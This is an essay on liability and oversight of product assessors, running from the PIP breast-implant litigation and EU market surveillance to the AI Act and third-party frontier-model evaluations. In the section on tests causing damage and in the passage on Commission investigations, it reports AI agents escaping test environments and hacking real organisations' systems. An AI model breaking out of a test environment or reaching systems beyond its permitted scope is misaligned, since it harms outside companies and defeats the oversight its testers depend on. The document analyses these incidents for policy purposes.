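The Bundesgerichtshof returned to the subject in *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020). German law sometimes lets a third party claim under a contract that was also meant to protect them. The court held that patients could not use this route against TÜV Rheinland. *External conformity assessment procedures for high-risk AI-systems* (Winau, Kaiser and colleagues) explains that a maker hires a notified body to get its product onto the market, and the court would not assume that the maker also wanted to give patients rights under the contract.

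But the court did accept, in principle, that a patient could claim damages from the notified body if it had broken a rule meant to protect her. She would still have to prove the breach, the fault and the link to her injury, which nobody in Germany has done. By November 2023, TÜV Rheinland counted more than 240 German decisions in its favour and said courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also dismissed claims.

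In France the result changed several times:

- In November 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable. About 1,600 women and half a dozen distributors had sought more than €50 million, according to DW's *TÜV liable in PIP trial* (2013). TÜV Rheinland had to pay the women €5.8 million in advance.
- In July 2015 the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault. The women had to pay the money back, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported, and the distributors lost a claim for €28 million.
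- In January 2017 the Toulon court, deciding other cases, ordered first payments of €3,000 each to 20,000 women, or €60 million in total.
- In October 2018 the Cour de cassation applied the Schmitt test and overturned the 2015 decision, as Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) describes. It sent that case to Paris.
- In February 2021 the appeal court in Aix confirmed the 2017 judgments for 13,456 women. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon du 20 janvier* (2021) adds that another 6,205 had no admissible claim, because their papers did not show that they had the certified model.
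- In May 2021 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also found fault, but only for a limited period, which Le Quotidien du Médecin gives as September 2006 to April 2010. It awarded the women first payments of €3,000 or €6,000.

Both 2021 decisions went to the Cour de cassation, which ruled in May 2023. It confirmed the finding of fault against TÜV Rheinland in the Aix case but sent the damages back for a new decision. The Aix judges had made TÜV Rheinland pay for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors could not have spotted the missing orders before November 2004. The Paris judges had chosen too late a date, since the shortage of gel had been visible well before September 2006, as the court pointed out in *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023).

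The second ruling also criticises the auditors more strongly. Auditors from TÜV Rheinland's French sister company had found large, recurring problems with sterilisation and complaint handling. They played these down, recommended that PIP keep its certificate, and grew steadily closer to the firm. The court added that women outside the EU could claim too, because the CE mark had encouraged them to trust the implants.

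TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes that the cases went to the appeal court in Lyon, whose decisions the parties can again challenge in the Cour de cassation. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two further rulings by the Cour de cassation, from January and June 2024, and reports that the court held a certifier could be liable where it should have made inspections that might have exposed the defect.

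Some women have received individual awards in the meantime. In early 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 victims between €7,000 and just over €37,000 each, an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). A year later a court awarded more than €10 million to 605 women, most of them British, and rejected 714 other claims, according to Implant-Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024), a summary of a news agency report. The average award was again about €16,500.

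### Why did the courts disagree?

They applied the same directive to the same factory, but I think differences in the law and the evidence explain most of their disagreement.

The Court of Justice left this part of the question to national law. French law has a general rule that anyone whose fault causes a loss must compensate for it, while under German law a claimant must fit her case into one of several narrower categories, each with its own conditions. Winau and colleagues describe French law as much clearer and easier for victims.

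The French judges also had better evidence. A French criminal investigation had reconstructed PIP's gel orders year by year and questioned the auditors, who said that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit. This evidence turned a general complaint that TÜV Rheinland should have looked harder into a specific one about November 2004. In Schmitt's case, by contrast, the courts decided that no warning sign existed, which settled the matter because the legal test depended on warning signs.

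Many of the women were not yet ill. French courts compensate the anxiety of living with an implant that may rupture, and most of the €3,000 payments were for this anxiety. The German court that first heard Schmitt's claim considered a mere risk to health, including a higher risk of cancer, not to be an injury that deserved compensation (quoted in van Leeuwen, 2014, *PIP Breast Implants, the EU's New Approach for Goods and Market Surveillance*).

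Van Leeuwen also quotes the first Toulon judgment on an event in 2000, when American inspectors visited PIP without warning, found violations in its manufacturing and quality control, and banned its implants from the US market. The judges thought a notified body should have known about this. TÜV Rheinland replied that nobody had told it of the American decision. Both may be right, and the episode suggests that regulators should send such findings directly to the certifier to avoid later disputes about what it should have known.

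### What is a skipped check worth?

Liability compensates victims, but it also gives an assessor a reason to be careful. Suppose a thorough check costs €200,000, and skipping it raises the chance of a €500 million harm by 0.1 percentage points. The extra expected harm is

0.001 × €500,000,000 = €500,000

An assessor that must pay for the whole harm is better off spending the €200,000 on the check. If its contract caps its liability at €1 million, skipping the check costs it only 0.001 × €1,000,000 = €1,000 in expectation. It saves €199,000, and everyone else is €500,000 worse off.

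| What the assessor would have to pay | Expected cost of skipping the check | Is the €200,000 check worth it to the assessor? |
|---|---|---|
| The full €500 million | €500,000 | Yes |
| The full sum, but victims win only 30% of the time | €150,000 | No |
| At most €50 million, because it has no more money or insurance | €50,000 | No |
| At most €1 million, under a contractual cap | €1,000 | No |

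The check would pay for itself only if the liability cap were at least €200 million. Even without a cap, victims would need to win at least 40% of the time. In the PIP breast implant litigation, victims have won nothing in Germany, and many in France have waited more than a decade for a final award.

A contractual cap on liability doesn't usually bind a patient, who has signed nothing. It limits what the client can recover from the assessor, including money the client has paid to victims, so it matters most when the client is solvent and compensates the victims itself. An assessor can get similar protection against patients' claims by making the client promise to reimburse it, but that promise is worthless if the client goes bankrupt, as PIP did.

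A notified body's clients can also sue it. If it wrongly refuses a certificate, it may owe the manufacturer lost profits. If it owes patients nothing for wrongly granting one, it faces less legal risk by approving whenever it is in doubt. Winau and colleagues report that the Federal Court relied on this imbalance when it accepted that patients could have a claim.

Winau and colleagues also model what competition does to certifiers. Careful certifiers have higher costs than those that sign without looking, so if nobody pays for mistakes, the careless ones can charge less and drive the others out. Signing without looking stops being profitable when

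fee < share of bad products × chance of discovery × (damages + fine)

If the fee is €50,000, one product in ten is bad and someone discovers one bad certificate in 20, damages and fines must be more than €10 million per case for the expected penalty to exceed the fee. This calculation assumes that victims and authorities pursue every case they know about, so the true figure would be higher.

### Would anyone still do the work?

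The standard objection to full liability is that it would drive assessors out of business or make them impossible to insure. A lawyer for PIP's victims told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the total came to €6 billion, at €15,000 for each of 400,000 women, and no certifier allows for a bill that large when setting its fees.

The objection is strongest against strict liability, under which the assessor pays even if it was careful. Suppose a 0.05% chance of the €500 million harm remains after the €200,000 check. An assessor liable for every such harm would need to add €250,000 to each bill to cover that risk. The French and German courts have required fault, so a careful assessor should owe nothing.

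But judges decide whether an assessor was careful after they have seen the harm. If a careful assessor still had a one in five chance of losing in court, the expected cost would be €50,000 per job. Clients could pay that, but the assessor would face a single judgment of €500 million once in 10,000 jobs, and no small firm would survive it.

Insurance spreads this kind of risk well when an insurer has thousands of similar customers and a long record of claims. Frontier AI has only a few assessors and no record of claims against them, and one serious flaw could affect several models at once. Insurers have good reason to be wary, so the objection is more convincing for AI than for implants.

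Insurance can also remove the incentive it was meant to support. If the insurer pays for everything at a fixed premium, an assessor loses nothing by skipping the check. Making the assessor pay the first €1 million hardly helps, because skipping the check would then cost it only €1,000 in expectation, the same as under the cap. The insurer has to find out which customers do the checks and charge more to those that don't.

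A reasonable compromise would base the liability cap on the possible harm instead of the fee, require insurance up to that amount, and lift the cap for an assessor that was grossly negligent or dishonest. A public or industry fund could compensate victims for losses above the cap. Many countries treat nuclear power stations in roughly this way. An assessor would then survive an honest mistake but could still lose everything it owned if it reported tests it had never run.

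### Which of these rules reach AI assessors?

The EU AI Act requires notified bodies to take out appropriate liability insurance for their assessments, unless their member state accepts the liability or does the work itself. It doesn't specify an amount. The medical device rules are a little more demanding, since the cover must match the risk of the devices and the countries where the body works. The AI Act also allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a notified body that neglects its main duties. These fines encourage care but don't go to the victims. They improve on the 2021 draft, in which Winau and colleagues found an express fine only for giving authorities wrong or misleading information.

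None of this applies to a firm that tests a frontier model under a private contract. It need not have any insurance at all.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The directive can hold liable manufacturers, component makers, importers and anyone who substantially modifies a product, and in some cases distributors, warehousing firms and online platforms. It does not list certifiers or other assessors, so a victim who wants compensation from them must still prove fault under national law, as the women with PIP implants had to.

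The directive could still affect assessors indirectly. Once a victim has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which may include an outside assessor's report. If the assessor warned of the defect in that report, the developer will find it harder to defend itself. If the assessor missed the defect, the developer may want it to pay part of the compensation, and the liability cap in the assessor's contract may limit that amount.

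Few of these contracts are public, so normal caps are hard to determine. Professional firms commonly limit their liability to the fee or a small multiple of it. A firm that charged €500,000 and accepted liability for twice its fee would have the €1 million cap in the example. For METR or Transluce, which take no fee from the developer, the same formula gives zero. A cap for unpaid assessors has to be based on something else, such as the insurance they can afford, and the developer could reasonably pay the premium.

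AI assessors may be more exposed to liability than notified bodies in one respect. German law can hold an expert liable to an outsider if everyone involved could see that the outsider would rely on the expert's work. The Federal Court refused to apply this rule to TÜV Rheinland, partly because patients could not see its assessment. AI assessors often publish their reports so that customers and governments will read them. A court might still decide that the general public is too large a group to protect, but a company that received the report before buying the model would have a better case.

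The victim would also have to show which model caused the harm. More than 6,000 women's claims failed in Aix because they could not prove that they had the certified implant, even though it was a physical object in their bodies. Someone harmed by an AI model may have no record of the version, settings or filters in use at the time. Liability could not work unless developers kept those records.

### Immunity for the assessor, an advantage for the developer

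Some American proposals would reduce assessors' liability. The draft Great American AI Act, for example, would give immunity to independent verification organisations (IVOs). There is a decent argument for some immunity, since the field is young, the pool of assessors is small, and a developer that dislikes a report could otherwise ruin a non-profit with a lawsuit. Protection from such lawsuits would make assessors more willing to publish critical findings.

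Protection against claims by injured people, by contrast, reduces the damages in the formula for careless certifiers to zero, leaving only fines and reputation to deter them. Lawmakers can easily shield an assessor from its client's claims over an honest but unwelcome finding while leaving victims free to sue over gross negligence. An immunity that covered both kinds of claim would repeat, on a larger scale, the imbalance that worried the German court.

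Connecticut gives verified developers an evidentiary benefit, which means that verification can count in their favour when a court decides whether they acted properly. Benefits of this kind vary in strength. The weakest let a judge or jury hear that the developer passed an assessment and give that fact whatever weight they like. Under the strongest, the court presumes that the developer took enough care unless the victim proves otherwise.

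A strong legal benefit makes the certificate valuable whether or not the assessment improves safety. Suppose a developer faces a 0.1% chance of causing a €500 million harm, and victims would win 60% of the time. Its expected liability is €300,000. If the certificate cuts the victims' chances to 30%, the developer saves €150,000 in expectation, even if the assessment led to no changes. The developer would therefore pay more for an assessor that was certain to approve than for one that might refuse.

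Verified companies should still get some benefit in court. Without it, some developers would not bother with verification, and a company that invited real scrutiny deserves some credit. But the benefit should depend on what the assessor examined. A court could limit it to the version and use described in the report, and withdraw it if the developer had hidden relevant information. PIP held valid certificates for years, and they should not have counted as evidence of good conduct.

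Giving assessors immunity and developers an evidentiary benefit is more worrying than doing either alone. The developer could cite the assessor's approval in its defense, which would weaken a victim's claim against it, and the victim could not sue the assessor for having given that approval. A legislature that wants both should at least require insurance or a compensation fund.

### When the test does the damage

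A certifier usually causes harm by missing a problem. An AI assessor can also cause harm directly, because some tests require a model to attack computer systems, and the model may reach real ones. Incidents of this kind happened in 2026, with different parties running the tests.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's internal testing. METR and Redwood Research investigated only afterwards, so this was not a failure by outside assessors, and any claim by Hugging Face over the break-in itself would naturally be against OpenAI.

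In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, by contrast, an outside assessor had set some of the conditions that made an accident possible, since by OpenAI's account the institute had turned on internet access and turned off the filters. That doesn't prove the institute was careless. Realistic tests may need both changes, and OpenAI had supplied a model that could run without its filters.

Product liability law would do little to help the victim of such an accident. The new EU directive lets individuals, but not companies, claim compensation, and a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that it never put the product on the market. A model in a pre-release test is usually not on the market. The victim would have to rely on ordinary negligence law and ask who failed to take a sensible precaution.

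Only the developer knows what the model did in earlier tests and how strong its safeguards are, and only the assessor knows how the network is set up and which machines are supposed to be targets. If the contract doesn't assign the job of checking that the targets are simulated, each may assume the other has done it. They should agree beforehand who checks this, who monitors the test, who can stop it, and who warns an outside company if something escapes.

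An assessor's insurance may not cover the risk either. A policy for professional mistakes typically covers claims from a client or reader who relied on a bad report, but may not cover claims from a stranger whose servers the model has broken into. An assessor that runs hacking tests should check its policy before the first test.

When the assessor is a small non-profit, the simplest solution would be for the developer to first compensate any outsiders harmed by a test, whoever ran it, and then recover a share from the assessor if the assessor had been careless. The developer nearly always has more money, and it benefits from the results. Victims would also not have to spend years establishing who made the mistake, such as leaving an internet connection on. A government institute that tests a model on its own initiative is a harder case because the developer may not have wanted the test, so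 the state should pay first.

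## Who checks after the certificate is issued?

Courts usually deal with a dangerous product after it has hurt someone. The EU tries to catch it sooner through market surveillance, in which public authorities check products already on sale and can order fixes or withdrawal. The EU relies heavily on these checks because products can reach the market easily. No official has to look at a phone charger or its paperwork before the first sale. An implant needs a notified body's certificate, but a certificate issued in one member state allows sale in all 27, so one lenient body can affect patients across the EU. At PIP, health inspectors found the unapproved gel that the notified body had missed.

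### From a complaint to a recall

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* lists the minimum powers that every European Union member state must give its market surveillance authorities. Suppose a customer complains that a charger became hot enough to melt its case.

The authority can investigate the complaint, but it doesn't need one to start. The regulation requires authorities to choose what to check by risk, taking into account known hazards, the seller's record, complaints and press reports. An inspector can buy the charger under a false name, so the seller cannot pick the sample. The inspector can then take it apart. The authority can demand the technical documentation, the charger's software, the number sold and a list of other models with the same design. It can also inspect the importer's premises without warning. If the importer produces a test report from an accredited laboratory, the authority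 must take "due account" of it but may still run its own test.

If the charger fails, the authority explains its grounds and normally gives the importer at least 10 working days to respond. In an emergency, it can act before hearing from the importer. It then orders the importer to correct the problem by a set date. The importer might have to change the design, withdraw the charger (stop the sale of units still in the supply chain) or recall it (get back units that customers already have). If the importer does nothing, the authority must restrict or ban sales, or have the product withdrawn or recalled. The authority must also have a procedure for verifying that the importer complied, and member states may let it charge the importer for the work.

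When the risk is serious and extends beyond one country, the authority must immediately alert the Commission through a rapid information system, now called Safety Gate, which passes alerts to the other member states. Once an authority in one member state decides that a product is non-compliant, authorities in the others must presume the same unless their own investigation shows otherwise. Portuguese authorities can therefore rely on an Estonian finding about a charger without repeating the test.

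### One import in 12,000

These are strong powers, but authorities use them on very few products. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, cites Commission figures showing that authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before. That is roughly 46,000 products in a union of about 450 million people. The Commission called market surveillance "insufficient" and national performance uneven.

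Checks at the border have not kept up with online shopping.

| Year | Low-value parcels entering the EU | Customs checks per million imports |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.4 billion | 203 |
| 2023 | 2.4 billion | 124 |
| 2024 | 4.6 billion | 82 |
| 2025 | 5.8 billion (informal figure) | Not given |

The rate fell because imports grew, so customs officers may be working as hard as before. But at 82 checks per million, they check about one import in 12,000. If a seller posted 500 dangerous toys in separate parcels and customs checked at random, officers would have about a 4% chance of opening any of them. For 10,000 toys the chance would be 56%, but opening one parcel doesn't stop the other 9,999 unless someone traces them. Customs officers do target risky goods, which improves these odds.

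Between April and June 2025, customs and market surveillance authorities examined toys and small electronic devices from four major online marketplaces. They found that 55% broke at least one rule, and that 84% of those tested in laboratories were dangerous. These figures don't describe the average parcel, because the authorities chose types of product they expected to fail and probably sent the most suspicious ones to the laboratories. But they suggest that more targeted checks would find more dangerous products.

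The number of alerts is harder to interpret. Member states reported 4,671 dangerous non-food products in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2022. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) points out that these figures cannot show whether products became less safe or authorities looked harder. Counts of flaws in AI models have the same problem, since a model with many published flaws may have had many testers.

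Direct imports also make corrective orders harder to enforce. Shops used to buy from an importer with a warehouse and a bank account in the EU, whereas a marketplace seller may be on another continent. For many products, the regulation therefore requires a business in the EU that keeps the documents and cooperates with authorities, but sellers often leave out the details needed to find it. When authorities checked online listings in 2025, only 68% had the required information about this EU contact. A similar exercise in 2026 covered nearly 1,700 listings for childcare and gym products, and 42% lacked key details, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026). In six cases in the 2025 exercise, products reappeared after large platforms had taken them down.

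BEUC notes in a separate checklist for reform that national authorities say they have too few staff and too little expertise. Governments also have a weak incentive to hire more inspectors, because a country that hires fewer keeps all the savings, while many of the dangerous products end up with buyers in other countries. An authority can ask a counterpart abroad for information, which should arrive within 30 days, but the counterpart may refuse if helping would substantially impair its own work.

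### What the Commission wants to change

The Commission planned to propose new rules in the third quarter of 2026 as part of its European Product Act. By 10 September it had a draft that would make online marketplaces liable, introduce a market surveillance fee and centralise enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026). The European Parliament and national governments must agree before such a proposal becomes law, so the 2019 regulation still applies.

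Making marketplaces liable would address the missing importer most directly. The EU's Digital Services Act does not make a marketplace liable for the products others sell on it, and a planned customs reform would only let it choose to take on an importer's duties. A marketplace liable for dangerous chargers would have a reason to check sellers itself, and authorities could find it when they needed to. The fee could also help if it rose with the number of imports and went to the inspectors, because their budget would then grow with their workload.

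Opinions differ somewhat on centralising market surveillance. France has called for an EU-level authority, and the industry groups BusinessEurope and Orgalim support one as long as it does not take over all the work of national authorities. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, concluded in April 2026 that the problems come from enforcement, not the rules. That conclusion is harder to judge because, as Ashton notes, the Commission scheduled its evaluation of the current regulation for the fourth quarter, after the proposal.

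### Who acts on a bad finding about an AI model?

These inspection rates are already low, and Brundage and colleagues write that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products do. An authority that finds a dangerous charger at least has a procedure to follow, whereas an AI assessor that finds a dangerous flaw can tell the developer and, if its contract allows, the public.

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, examines what happens next. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, many of them neutral or favourable. The researchers kept the 211 that reported an adverse result about an identifiable model or developer and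 might, by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks, point to a credible hazard.

Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86%).

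Governments did not do much more. Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, and that only one case involved binding action.

The 86% measures how often companies were publicly silent, and a company might fix a flaw without meeting the definition. It may not want to draw attackers' attention to the flaw. Its own staff may have found the problem earlier, so it sees no reason to credit an outsider, or it may have retrained the next model in a way that happened to remove the flaw. The study also relies on published reports, so it may miss problems that a developer fixes while working with an assessor before release.

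So the true rate of inaction is probably below 86%, but nobody outside the companies can say how far below. If developers had quietly fixed half of the 154, 77 significant findings would still be open, or 43% of the total. The 86% could also be too low, since a company can announce a safeguard that doesn't work. METR has not verified OpenAI's fixes to its monitoring, for example. An importer's promise to fix a charger would raise the same doubt, so the product rules require a way to verify the correction.

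### Hiring software in New York

A legal duty to publish audits does not solve this by itself. In 2021, New York City passed a law on software that screens job applicants, and it began enforcing the law in July 2023. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software. The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. The law does not define a failing result, so an employer can publish a bad audit and keep using the software.

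Few employers published anything. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators, acting as job seekers, searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. This does not prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only software that largely determines the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. A company that posted no audit may use no such software, may have decided that a human recruiter makes the real decision, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues could not tell which, just as Casper and colleagues could not tell whether a fix was unannounced or had never been made.

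The city could have found out by asking, but in a December 2025 audit, New York's State Comptroller criticized how the city's consumer protection department enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, most of the calls did not reach the right department.

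In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva conclude that the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. They are probably right, but a broader law would also have needed better enforcement. Complaints work reasonably well for chargers because a customer notices when one melts, but a rejected job applicant usually doesn't know that software scored them, let alone how it scored everyone else. Many failures of AI models are similarly hard for the people affected to notice, so an authority that waits for complaints will miss them.

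### The Commission's powers since August

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers build. Developers must keep technical documentation unless their model is free and open-source and does not pose what the Act calls systemic risk. If a model does pose systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

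The Commission's powers follow roughly the same path as a charger investigation:

- It can demand documents and information from the developer.
- If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer may have to give access through a programming interface or to the source code.
- It can require the developer to comply with the Act or, after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concerns, to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, or have it withdrawn or recalled.
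- It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access.

When the same company provides a model and a product built on it, such as a chatbot, the Act also gives the Commission's AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over that product. The Office could therefore buy access to the product under a false name, as an inspector can buy a charger.

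An outside assessor has no guaranteed way to bring a finding into this process. Companies that build products on a model have a formal right to complain to the AI Office. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation. An assessor can write to the office or the panel, but the Act doesn't oblige the Commission to reply within a set time. The assessor's contract may also forbid it from passing on what it learned.

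The first real test may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The companies may argue that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so whether it applies could depend on how the Commission classifies a test that was meant to stay in a simulation but reached a real company's servers. Some of the models may also have been on sale already, which would make the exemption harder to invoke.

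An investigation can show that the Commission is willing to use its powers, but it is a response to incidents that the companies disclosed. Finding undisclosed problems takes more routine work.

### Sampling, a register and deadlines

Several steps that authorities take for granted with chargers have no equivalent yet for frontier models.

| Step | A charger in the EU | A frontier model in the EU |
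|---|---|---|
| Routine sampling | Authorities buy and test products, though few of them | No standing programme |
| Complaints | Anyone can complain to a national authority | Only companies that build on the model have a formal right |
| Shared record of findings | Safety Gate | None |
| Deadline for correction | The authority sets one | The Commission could demand a fix, but an assessor's finding starts no clock |
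| Check that the fix worked | The authority must have a procedure | Depends on the assessor's next contract |

Routine sampling would probably be cheaper for AI than for chargers. An authority could open ordinary customer accounts and send the same kinds of request every week, with fresh wording. Suppose a model normally gives harmful answers to 1% of these requests, and an update raises that to 3%. If the authority sends 300 independent requests a week and investigates whenever seven or more answers are harmful, it has about an 80% chance of noticing the change in the first week. It would also get one or two false alarms a year, which it could check by sending another 300 requests. The accounts should not be identifiable as the authority's, or the developer could treat them differently.

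Sampling of this kind covers only what customers can reach. It can show that a safeguard has weakened, but not what an unreleased model does inside the company. Kalkar and colleagues point out that even businesses that use AI tools rarely have the information they need from the developer to evaluate those tools in their own setting. An authority could demand that information, which is one reason sampling should not be left to customers.

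A shared register of findings would track each flaw until somebody confirmed the fix, whereas the register of assessments that would expose test-shopping would record only that a test took place. Each entry would give the model version, the flaw's severity, when the developer learned of it, how the developer responded and who retested it. Details that could help an attacker would stay confidential. Casper and colleagues had to assemble something like this by hand from 449 reports, and could include the developer's response only where the developer had chosen to publish it.

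The register should accept findings from people no developer has hired. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI, argues that policy discussions concentrate on pre-release tests by developers' own staff or contractors and overlook independent researchers, who are more numerous and can react quickly to new problems. Opening the register to the public will bring in many poor reports, so someone has to reproduce each finding before it counts against a developer. This is quick when the attack has been logged. An attack that works on one model often works on others, so other developers could test for it as soon as the entry appeared.

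Deadlines are harder to set. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. That could be too long for a leading AI developer, which releases a new model about every two months. By the deadline, the flawed model might no longer be the main one, and its successor might have inherited the flaw. Ninety days could also be too short if the only real fix is to retrain the model. A workable rule might give the developer a few days to limit the danger, for example by restricting a feature or adding a filter, and longer to correct the cause. The deadline would apply to the flaw rather than the model version, so releasing a successor would not end the developer's obligation to fix it.

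The EU already has something similar for incidents. Under a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, developers should send the Commission a first report within two to 15 days, depending on how serious the harm is. These deadlines apply only to reporting. If an assessor finds a flaw that has not yet led to an incident, the developer decides whether and when to fix it, and Casper and colleagues' study suggests that the public seldom hears what the developer decided.

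## What happens to a regulator that relies on private assessors?

If the Commission ordered a developer to fix a flaw, officials would have to judge whether the fix worked. They could hire an outside assessor, but someone would still have to judge whether the assessor's answer was sound. Regulators of medical devices, cars and aircraft have all relied on work they could not judge, and each spent years repairing the damage.

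Regulators have good reasons to delegate. Private firms often employ the people who know a technology best, and can pay them more than a ministry can. They can also hire when applications rise, while a public body has to wait for its next budget. The client usually pays for the assessment. In 2019 the acting head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft, told senators that taking back all its delegated work would require roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

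A regulator that relies on private assessors gradually loses the ability to judge their work. An engineer who has assessed fifty braking systems can tell when a test report looks odd. Once the regulator stops doing assessments, its new staff never get that experience, and the older ones retire or join the firms they used to supervise. Officials still read the reports, but mostly to check that nothing is missing. The decline is easy to miss because a regulator that can't recognise poor assessments will record very few of them. The finance ministry sees approvals continuing with fewer staff and has little reason to pay for more.

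### Fewer notified bodies and a long queue

Before the PIP scandal, each EU member state designated and supervised its own notified bodies, and other countries had little say. A small state might have only a few officials to do this work.

In 2013 the Commission and the member states began joint assessments of notified bodies, and made them compulsory later that year. The teams examine a body's files on real devices as well as its written procedures. Experts from other countries have no local firm to protect, and officials from a small authority learn by working with colleagues from a larger one. SRA's *New-style joint audits of EU medtech notified bodies start to bite* reported that the visits appeared to be having some effect.

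The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from 78 in 2012 to fewer than 60 by 2017. The Dutch health minister counted ten that had lost their designation by late 2014. Others merged or gave up the work, and some kept their designation for fewer kinds of device. These figures are good evidence that authorities became stricter, but weaker evidence that the remaining bodies got better at spotting dangerous implants.

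The Medical Device Regulation then made every notified body apply for designation again, under tougher rules. The first to succeed was BSI's British arm, in January 2019, 20 months after the regulation entered into force. When the regulation began to apply in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic, only about 20 bodies held a designation. They had to assess new devices and reassess thousands of old ones, and each file now took longer.

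The Commission reported that by October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. About 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. Hospitals risked losing devices that nobody had found fault with. Doctors also warned that manufacturers were dropping products for small groups of patients, such as children with heart defects.

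In March 2023, EU lawmakers gave manufacturers that had begun the process until the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others. Some devices that notified bodies approved under the old rules may therefore still be on sale more than 17 years after French inspectors found PIP's unapproved gel. In December 2025, the Commission proposed loosening the regulation itself, including the five-year limit on certificates.

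Stricter supervision was probably right, but lawmakers removed assessors and added work at the same time. They could have waited to start the manufacturers' deadline until enough notified bodies had been redesignated. If a legislature makes AI assessments compulsory before enough assessors are approved, it will also have to choose between blocking products and postponing its own law.

### A car approved in another country

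National authorities approve new types of car in the EU, and an approval from one is valid in all member states. The manufacturer chooses the authority and pays its fees. "Technical services", which are often private laboratories, do much of the testing. Before the diesel scandal, an authority that questioned a manufacturer too closely could lose its business to a neighbouring country, and might also upset an important employer at home. A public regulator can therefore face the same pressure as a private certifier.

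Germany could do little in 2016 when it found a problem with diesel cars that Fiat had submitted for approval in Italy. Its authority tested the cars and reported that their pollution controls cut back after about 22 minutes, shortly after the official test, which lasted about 20 minutes, would have ended. Fiat denied using an illegal device, and the Italian government accepted its explanation that the engine needed protection. Germany could not withdraw the Italian approval, so it asked the Commission to mediate. In 2017 the Commission opened legal proceedings against Italy.

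Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, made several changes:

- Each member state must check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 that it registered the year before, and at least a fifth of these checks must concern emissions.
- A country that finds a fault can act against the car on its own market, whichever authority approved it.
- The Commission can test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.
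- The Commission also reviews how the national authorities do their work.

These checks are cheap. A country that registers 2.8 million vehicles a year, about as many as Germany, has to test 70. Even at €50,000 per test, that would cost €3.5 million, or €1.25 for each new vehicle. The political difficulty was greater, because governments with large car industries had to let the Commission challenge their own authorities' decisions.

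Manufacturers can still choose where to apply, so authorities still gain from being lenient, but the reform made their leniency more likely to be discovered. That may be enough if the Commission uses its powers, since a fine at the maximum rate on a popular model would run into billions of euros.

### Boeing's engineers, working for the FAA

Since 2009 the FAA has let large companies run units of their own employees who check designs on its behalf. Boeing pays the engineers in its unit, but their approval counts as the FAA's. The FAA had previously appointed such people itself and dealt with them directly, but under the new system Boeing selected them and they dealt with the agency through its managers. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, its unit had about 1,500 members, while the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff.

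The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and let it act on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings led MCAS to repeatedly push down the noses of two aircraft. Both crashed, and 346 people died.

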